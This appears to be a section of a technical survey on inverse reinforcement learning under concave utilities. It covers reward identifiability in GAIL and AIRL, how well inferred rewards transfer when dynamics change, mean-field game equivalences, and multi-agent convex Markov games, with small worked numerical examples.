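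Although more than one reward fits the expert, they all lead to the same policy, because the strict concavity of policy entropy makes d_E the only solution for each of them, as in the GAIL theorem. Without a strictly concave term, this uniqueness fails, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal and so fits every expert.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the formula to any objective ⟨r,d⟩ − R(d) with a known convex regulariser R. If R is differentiable and the expert visits every state-action pair, the rewards that explain its behaviour are ∇R(d_E) plus potential shaping. If the expert never visits some pairs, the reward at those pairs could also be lower by any amount.

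The observer has to know R. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, an agent can maximise state entropy with p = q = 0.556. An observer who knows that this is the agent's objective infers the reward log d_E(s) + 1, which is the same in both states, and correctly concludes that the agent has no further preferences. An observer who assumes policy entropy with λ = 1 infers a reward of log 0.556 for the action leading to B and log 0.444 for the action leading to A, and wrongly concludes that the agent prefers B.

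A hidden constraint has a similar effect. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent whose objective includes policy entropy chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. The agent takes it exactly 75% of the time, so an observer who doesn't know about the limit infers that the actions' values differ by log 3, or 1.10. The observer then predicts the same behaviour without the limit, when the agent would actually choose the better action 88% of the time.

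### What remains of GAIL's cost

GAIL also produces a cost, log D(s,a), from its discriminator D. At GAIL's optimum without an entropy term, the learner matches the expert and D is 1/2 at every state-action pair the expert visits. If the expert visits every pair, the cost is constant, so it gives an agent in another environment no information about the task. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call the discriminator unsuitable as a reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

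During training, the cost shows only how the learner differs from the expert. It is lower at state-action pairs the learner visits less often than the expert does, and this signal disappears once the learner matches the expert.

A policy-entropy term with weight λ > 0 preserves some information in the reward −log D. The learner's policy π is then soft-optimal for this reward, so by the formula above the reward equals λ log π(a|s) plus potential shaping. But the reward flattens as λ shrinks, and most of the GAIL experiments had no entropy term.

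### When the environment changes

For a general concave utility F, the gradient ∇F(d_E) is the natural candidate for the inferred reward. The expert is optimal for this reward, but the reward describes the expert's preferences only near its current behaviour.

Suppose the door from A to B sticks in the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, so switching at A works only 5% of the time. An agent that maximises state entropy tries the door at every step and stays at B once it arrives. This gives d(B) = 0.045/0.145 = 0.310, the highest possible value. The gradient reward, −log d(s) − 1, is −0.628 at A and 0.170 at B, so the observer infers that a step at B is worth 0.80 more than a step at A.

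Then someone repairs the door. The inferred reward predicts that the agent will go to B and stay there, with d(B) = 0.9, but the agent keeps returning to A and divides its time evenly.

No other reward that depends only on the state would help. To fit the original behaviour, such a reward must assign B at least as high a value as A. If B's value is higher, the reward leads to the same wrong prediction, and if the two values are equal, it leads to no prediction.

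Inference can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the observer sees the agent with the working door, assumes policy entropy and infers the reward log π_E(a|s). The policy π_E is soft-optimal for this reward whatever the transition probabilities are (see the section on entropies). The observer therefore predicts that the agent will keep p = q = 0.556 if the door starts to stick, which would give d(B) = 0.048. The agent would in fact try the door at every step and reach d(B) = 0.310.

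Fu and colleagues found the same problem in the simplest version of their algorithm, AIRL. That version recovers log π_E, a reward they call "entangled" with the dynamics because it only encourages the agent to copy the expert's actions. They instead learn g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where s' is the next state, so that h absorbs the shaping and g depends only on the state. g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its transitions meet a further condition.

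Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for entropy and similar regularisers, an inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer to all nearby dynamics and all cost limits only if the observations determine it up to a constant. Observing two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can achieve this.

With finite data, even two experts may not be enough to recover a reward that transfers to a new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and a true reward of 1 in the second. The experts' actions have almost no influence on the next state, so the opposite reward, −1 in the second state, fits their behaviour almost as well. In a new environment, the agent can either remain in the first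 state or move permanently to the second. Training on the wrong reward loses 4.81 in total discounted reward plus entropy, or 0.48 after multiplying by 1 − γ. (These figures match the environment as described here, because the printed transition law seems to contain a misprint.) The paper replaces the yes-or-no condition on the experts' two environments with a measure of how much they differ, and proves that a large enough difference guarantees approximate transfer.

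All these guarantees assume that a fixed reward exists. If the agent may have a nonlinear utility, a second environment is also useful because it reveals the gradient at a different occupancy measure. With the working door, the agent's even split implies that A and B have equal rewards. But equal rewards would not explain why the agent tries the sticking door at every step. An observer who sees the agent in both environments can suspect that it has no fixed state reward.

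### Concave utilities as mean-field games

Geist and colleagues provide a way to describe a reward that changes with behaviour. In the mean-field game described earlier, each member of a very large population receives the gradient reward at the population's distribution d:

R(s,a,d) = ∂F(d)/∂d(s,a).

This is a potential game, meaning that all the rewards are derivatives of a single function, here F. The exploitability of a population measures how much one member could gain by changing its policy while everyone else continues as before:

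φ(d) = max over d′ in K of ⟨∇F(d), d′ − d⟩.

A population is in Nash equilibrium when φ(d) = 0, or equivalently when ⟨∇F(d), d′ − d⟩ ≤ 0 for every d′ in K. This is the optimality condition from the section on the concave objective, so when F is concave, the equilibria are the maximisers.

Without concavity, every maximiser is still an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not maximisers. For example, with the variance penalty from the section on the concave objective, a population that stays at A is in equilibrium because a single member who moved to B would lose 1 per step. The population's utility is 0 at A, but would be 0.72 if everyone moved to B.

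Exploitability is also the bound in the Frank–Wolfe method's stopping rule. It is useful when the best possible utility is unknown, for example when the agent has to match a target distribution that no policy can produce.

The two fields also share an algorithm. In fictitious play, a classic method for repeated games, each player responds optimally to the average of past behaviour. For a mean-field game, the update is

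d_{t+1} = (1 − 1/(t + 2)) d_t + d′/(t + 2),

where d_t is the average so far and d′ is the best response to it. This is Frank–Wolfe with step size 1/(t + 2). Starting from the uniform policy with the working door, d(B) goes through 0.45, 0.675, 0.45, 0.563, 0.45 and 0.525.

Geist and colleagues used this connection to derive what they believe is the first convergence rate for discrete-time fictitious play in mean-field games. With the standard Frank–Wolfe step size of about 2/t, exploitability after T rounds is at most of order 1/√T if the game has a concave potential and its rewards change at a bounded rate.

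They also tested whether an algorithm designed for games would work well on concave utilities. On a four-room grid with known dynamics, they compared fictitious play with online mirror descent on four tasks, which involved state entropy, a target distribution to match, a cost constraint and three simultaneous rewards. Mirror descent was faster on all four for about the same number of policy evaluations. On the state entropy task, the final utilities were almost identical, but mirror descent had much lower exploitability.

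### Inverse concave-utility learning

Çelikok and colleagues used this equivalence in 2024 to define inverse reinforcement learning for concave utilities. They were mainly interested in people with limited attention or planning ability. In their example, a captain prefers port A, but the direct route there passes through dangerous water. The captain knows that mistakes are likely and so sails to port B by a safer route. An observer who ignores the captain's limitations may conclude that the captain prefers B.

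They argue that standard inverse methods can fail completely, and state a lemma that for some concave utilities no fixed reward makes the expert optimal. The lemma is false, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal. The proof relies on the result by Zahavy and colleagues that there may be no fixed reward with the same set of optima as F, but this does not rule out a reward that has the expert as one of its optima. The difficulty with standard inverse methods is that rewards which fit the expert may predict its behaviour badly elsewhere.

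An alternative is to look for a reward function R(s,a,d) that depends on the population's occupancy measure d. Such a function is feasible if the expert's occupancy measure d_E is an equilibrium under it, meaning that the exploitability of d_E is zero. To check a candidate, one solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward R(s,a,d_E) and compares the best return with the expert's.

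The true gradient reward satisfies this definition, but other rewards can too, because the test evaluates R only at d_E. In the example with the sticking door, both the gradient of state entropy and a fixed reward of 0.80 for each step at B are feasible. They predict different behaviour once the door works. The observer needs either data from several environments or strong assumptions about the form of R to tell them apart.

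In the paper's first computational result, gradient methods can find a reward with exploitability at most ε in about 1/ε² iterations, provided that exploitability is convex in the reward's parameters and the reward is smooth. If the parameters allow a constant reward, these methods may return it.

A second theorem bounds the effect of errors in estimating d_E. Suppose every entry of the estimate is accurate to within ε, and R changes by at most L times the change in d. According to the theorem, a reward feasible for the estimate then gives the true expert an exploitability of at most 2Lε, and vice versa. This bound fails for a fixed reward, where L = 0. With the working door and a reward of 1 at B, suppose the expert goes to B and stays, while the estimated policy leaves B 1% of the time. The estimated policy has an exploitability of 0.008, not 0. The proof omits a term of at most the largest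 reward times the total absolute error in d_E. With that term added, more accurate estimates still lead to lower exploitability.

The printed formula requires only about 740 independent state-action pairs for an error of ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence, or about 3,000 after restoring a factor of two missing from the proof. However, in a large environment, small errors in every entry can add up to a large total error.

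Çelikok and colleagues mention query complexity in their abstract, but none of their theorems covers an observer who can question the agent or choose its environment. They also assume known transition probabilities and report no experiments. Their bounded-rate assumption excludes KL penalties unless the ratio between the two measures stays bounded.

### Games with concave utilities

Members of real groups influence one another and want different things. Gemp and colleagues introduced a model of this in *Convex Markov Games* (2024), where each player has a utility that is concave in that player's own occupancy measure. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) covers two players with opposite interests and adds a regularisation term to the utility.

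*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) restates the definition so that a player's utility depends on that player's occupancy measure and the other players' policies. If the others keep their policies fixed, each player faces a single-agent concave utility problem, so an observer can infer at most the gradient of each player's utility at the observed behaviour, up to shaping. The paper later allows utilities that couple the players' occupancy measures, such as one that rewards two robots for searching different rooms.

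Recent work on inference in games has mostly used ordinary rewards with a known entropy term. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a single Nash equilibrium can fit many different rewards, some of which change the nature of the game. They use entropy regularisation to make the equilibrium unique, but the entropy weight may have to be large. For example, if two players each earn 1 for choosing the same one of two actions, a weight of 0.1 leaves three equilibria. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) assumes that rewards are linear in known features and derives conditions under which observed play determines the feature weights. When play does not determine them, the method estimates the whole set of weights that fit.
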